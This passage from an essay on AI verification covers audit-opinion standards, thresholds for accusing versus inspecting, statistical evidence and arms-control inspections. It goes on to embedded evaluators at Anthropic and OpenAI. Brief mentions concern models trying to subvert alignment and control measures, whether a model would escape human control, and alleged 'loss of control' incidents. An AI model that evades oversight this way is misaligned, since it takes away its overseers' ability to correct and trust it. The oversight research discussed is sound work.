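| Taps and re-running | That guards and sensors have found every other exit | That the secure facility discloses only the agreed result | Traffic through the tapped cables |
| Compute logs | That the logs are complete and the auditor judges the labels well | That the auditor keeps its secrets | How the company divided its computing |
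| FlashProve | The mathematics, the checking software and the link between commitment and model | That proofs and their timing do not leak the weights | One reply |

Company logs could be used soonest, and they address the broadest question, but they rely heavily on the company's honesty. That may be acceptable when a government can fine or prosecute the company, but not between rival states. Rival states could use taps instead, because each side can watch the other's equipment.

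*AViD Workshop 2026* describes another option, trusted hardware, which uses chips that can certify which software they are running. Some processors already have this feature. It takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, but the overseer has to trust the chip's maker, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would do so.

Cankaya would prefer to replace the secure re-running facility with zero-knowledge proofs once they are good enough, which would remove one place where secrets could leak. The provider would have to be able to prove whichever reply the overseer picks, and FlashProve can't yet do that for the replies commercial services normally produce. This may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. At 58.8 seconds each, proofs for 3,000 randomly chosen short requests would take a single chip about 49 hours, and that sample would probably expose a provider that substituted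 another model on only 0.1% of such requests.

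## What a finding may claim and when to demand access

A cryptographic proof gives a definite yes or no, but most indirect methods leave the overseer with a probability and a list of assumptions. The overseer still has to write a finding that others can act on. It can report evidence of a violation, evidence of compliance, or too little evidence to say. People often mistake too little evidence for one of the other two. For example, they may call a data centre compliant because it never set off an alarm, or a state guilty because it keeps inspectors out.

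International Standard on Auditing 705 gives financial auditors fixed wording to prevent this. Under the Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), an auditor departs from a clean opinion either after concluding that the accounts contain a material misstatement or after failing to get enough good evidence to conclude that they don't. New Zealand's edition, from the standard-setter XRB, distinguishes accounts that are materially misstated from accounts that may be.

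The auditor then judges whether the problem is "pervasive". It is pervasive if, for example, it isn't confined to particular items or could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, according to *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA.

| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
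|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence was not available | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for the effects" of an error, or "except for the possible effects" of whatever the auditor could not check. A disclaimer gives no opinion. *SA 705 (Revised)*, the Indian edition of the auditing standard, allows an adverse opinion only if the auditor has obtained sufficient appropriate evidence. An auditor therefore can't give an adverse opinion just because a company refuses to open its books, however suspicious the refusal looks.

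The IAEA's glossary has a similar term, "anomaly", for an unusual condition that might occur if a state diverted nuclear material, or that prevents the agency from concluding that none was diverted. Examples include a broken seal and a refusal to admit inspectors. An anomaly opens an inquiry, which may well end with an innocent explanation.

A finding that there is too little evidence can still have consequences. Under the agency's standard agreement, its board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The agency's November wording on Iran closely follows that clause. Without such a consequence, a violator could always escape punishment by blocking the inspection. Anti-doping rules solve this problem by making it an offence to refuse a sample, so officials can punish the refusal without claiming that the athlete took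 a drug.

### How sure the overseer has to be

The probability an overseer needs depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of accusing an innocent party and M the cost of missing a real violation. An accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The accusation is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

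which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the overseer needs a probability of guilt above 90% to make an accusation. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%, if we read it as saying that a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss.

A request for access harms an innocent party much less. Suppose an inspection would do it a tenth of the harm that a miss would do to everyone else. If the inspection is certain to settle the matter, the threshold for requesting it is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. The flag that raised a 1% base rate to 16% in an earlier example therefore justifies an inspection but falls far short of justifying a punishment. At that base rate, reaching the 90% threshold for an accusation takes a likelihood ratio of 891, whereas reaching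 the threshold for an inspection takes only 9.9.

The threshold for demanding access also depends on how reliably an inspection detects violations. If it would detect only half of them, the overseer gains half as much from inspecting, and the threshold rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, which is slightly above the estimated probability of a violation in the flagged case.

The formula becomes more dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1%. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that US Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned this way after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. But the formula compares only two options. If a less drastic step, such as an inspection, would settle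 the question, the overseer should compare the drastic step with that one, not with doing nothing. A government that acts on a 1% chance still has to say that the chance is 1%, because high stakes can lower the threshold for acting without making a violation more likely.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, and the two sides will usually disagree about them, which is a good reason to settle the consequences before a case arises. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on declaring large AI training runs, in which both would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Cen and Alur make a related point about AI audits, where the threshold an auditor picks corresponds to a rate of false positives or false negatives. Choosing that rate is partly a political decision.

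### Whether statistics alone can justify a verdict

Some legal philosophers think a high probability is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people are watching a match and only 10 bought tickets. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 99%, above the 90% threshold, but most people feel that a court should not fine a spectator picked at random.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a verdict needs individualized evidence, meaning evidence with the right causal connection to what this defendant did. The ticket count has no such connection to any particular spectator, so even a correct verdict would be a matter of luck. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) start from a slightly different test, on which evidence is "sensitive" if the court would not have formed its belief had that belief been false. The ticket count fails this test, because the court would also believe that a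 spectator who had paid had not. They argue that sensitivity matters because of incentives. If the court fines everyone in the crowd, a ticket protects nobody, so the fines give people no reason to buy one.

Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) defend, with qualifications, the opposing view that a legal standard of proof is a probability threshold. Witnesses make mistakes too, so a court that convicts when testimony makes guilt 90% likely, but not when statistics make it 99% likely, accepts more errors to get the kind of evidence it prefers. A defender of probability can also say that the stadium case is less certain than it looks. A real court would want to know why nobody asked the spectator for a ticket, and that gap should lower its confidence.

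I think the dispute matters most to an overseer when a finding rests mainly on a high base rate. Suppose two cases both reach a 95% probability of violation, using tests that detect every violation. In one, the base rate is 1% and the likelihood ratio is 1,881, so an innocent party had about a 0.05% chance of producing the reading. In the other, 90% of the group are violators and the likelihood ratio is only about 2.1, so 47% of the innocent members would have produced it. The threshold rule treats the two cases alike. But an overseer who convicted on the second kind of evidence would punish nearly half of the group's honest members, and honest members would have little reason to stay honest.

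Most of the evidence in this field is statistical, but it is still about the individual. An athlete's blood score comes from that athlete's blood, though the doping panel may add a guess about how common doping is. The overseer can use the base rate to decide whom to inspect, since there is little objection to a tax office auditing the trades with the most evasion. The verdict should rest mainly on the likelihood ratio.

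### Confirming a suspicion

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers in Chicago who had changed their pupils' answers on standardized tests. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. They also looked for odd answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers, especially on hard questions that came after easy ones they had missed. Either sign could have an innocent cause, but a class with both was suspicious. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

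In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers test the method by retesting about 120 classes without letting teachers handle the answer sheets. More than half of the classes were under suspicion. The others included classes with large gains but normal answer patterns, and randomly chosen classes. On the retest, the suspected classes' scores fell by an average of more than a full school year's progress, while the other classes' scores stayed roughly the same.

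The retest needed comparison classes because scores can fall without cheating. A class chosen for an unusually high score was probably a bit lucky, so its next score should be lower, and pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Both reasons applied equally to the classes with large gains and normal answers, but their scores didn't fall. Cheating is therefore by far the best explanation for the drop in the suspected classes. The retest also provided new evidence, unlike a second look at the original answer sheets.

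Even then, Levitt later wrote, the evidence was strong enough to dismiss only about a dozen teachers. The school system had used a low threshold for a retest and a much higher one for dismissal, as the formula recommends. The retest is less informative about the detection rate, because it would mostly have missed teachers who cheated without leaving odd answer patterns.

The United States skipped much of this work when it made its "yellow rain" accusation. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, said the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins made by moulds as weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had reported the toxins in a few samples.

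Other laboratories could not confirm the result. A US Army laboratory found no such toxins in a much larger set of samples, and British government chemists found none in theirs. The yellow spots were full of digested pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, concluded with their colleagues that the spots were bee droppings, and on a trip to Thailand in 1984 they were caught in a shower of them. Bees drop this material whether or not anyone is attacking a village, so the spots did not show that an attack had occurred.

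The United States has not withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still think the refugees' accounts deserve a better explanation. The bee explanation removes most of the physical evidence for one particular accusation, though it doesn't prove that nobody attacked the Hmong. The finding should therefore have changed from "violation" to "too little evidence to say", but that change is hard for a government to make after its secretary of state has announced a verdict.

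### The right to go and look

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state may not refuse. The treaty's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The nuclear test-ban treaty sets a much higher threshold for action, because an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 council members approve it.

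The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them out of an area, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way. It can also delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Removing every trace of a nerve agent from a plant in that time would be difficult, but the operator of a data centre could delete a training run in minutes. An AI agreement with a similar delay would therefore need records that the operator had already sealed.

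In the treaty's first quarter-century, no state asked for a challenge inspection. Although the right is easy to write into a treaty, using it carries considerable risks. The accuser may have to expose its intelligence sources, it invites a challenge in return, and if inspectors find nothing, it has helped to clear the state it suspects. Routine and random inspections avoid much of this because they do not single out the inspected state. I suspect that the parties to an AI agreement that relied on challenges alone would make very few of them.

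Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can require access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. It can do so when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the company complies, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. Insufficient evidence is therefore enough to justify access, even if the Commission doesn't suspect wrongdoing. It may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

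### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

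Publication soon became the main difficulty. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that the findings or the evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

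Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers get much less access, study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

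METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, from a project that began before the pledge. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. KSL reports that METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration.

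These findings are careful, and "plausible" is an accurate word when the evidence points both ways, but almost nobody else can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. METR had direct access, but the public has to rely on METR's account of what it saw, which in the auditors' ranking is testimony from a knowledgeable and fairly independent source.

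Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. That may well be true, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could say the same, so the explanation alone offers little reassurance. METR's right to disclose the redactions offers more, as does the fact that it published conclusions less flattering than Anthropic's own.

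OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned and under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, and says that its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, but Transluce will report each request and the answer.

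Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a reassuring public report would cover only released models and give readers no evidence about the internal ones.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat. He also quotes a condition in Apollo's agreement that bars it from publishing anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule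 might filter out gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the evidence most likely to embarrass the company.

It also matters who chooses the overseer. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. METR takes no payment for its work, and Transluce is taking none for the pilot, so they are closer to third-party auditors. But they work by invitation, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control".

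More access won't help much if nobody has agreed what would count as a pass. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. The companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify or falsify, she says, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on opaque judgement. This seems right to me, and it is a serious objection to a system in which six people see the evidence and everyone else reads their conclusion. Still, even an outsider's opaque judgement is better than a company's unchecked claims.

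### What access gives away

States, like companies, worry about what visitors might learn, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that this worry is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. If no level of access is both reassuring enough and safe enough, the two sides reach no agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

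One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. UN inspectors had to study the security services that hid Iraq's weapons work, and those services also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Even a government with no weapons could have had good reason to keep such inspectors out.

The size of the problem depends on the technology. War on the Rocks cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them without seeing much that is secret. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or weapons, and an inspector who finds out which may also learn a company's process. AI data centres fall between the two. Large ones are easy to see, but the same chips can serve customers, researchers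 and an army. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

Better technology does not necessarily ease this trade-off. Satellites, sealed logs and the AI systems that analyse the results let an overseer learn more from outside, but they may also expose information unrelated to compliance. War on the Rocks points out that even a series of bare compliance totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with power readings, job advertisements and trade records. The article therefore calls for monitoring that can separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that lets the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work for advanced AI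 against a determined state.

The bargain is harder still because the inspected side has to consider what an adversary might extract from stored data with the tools of ten years from now. It therefore wants the overseer to delete each record after the check. But the overseer then can't re-examine an old finding if a source turns out to be false or someone finds another explanation for the evidence, as happened with the bees.
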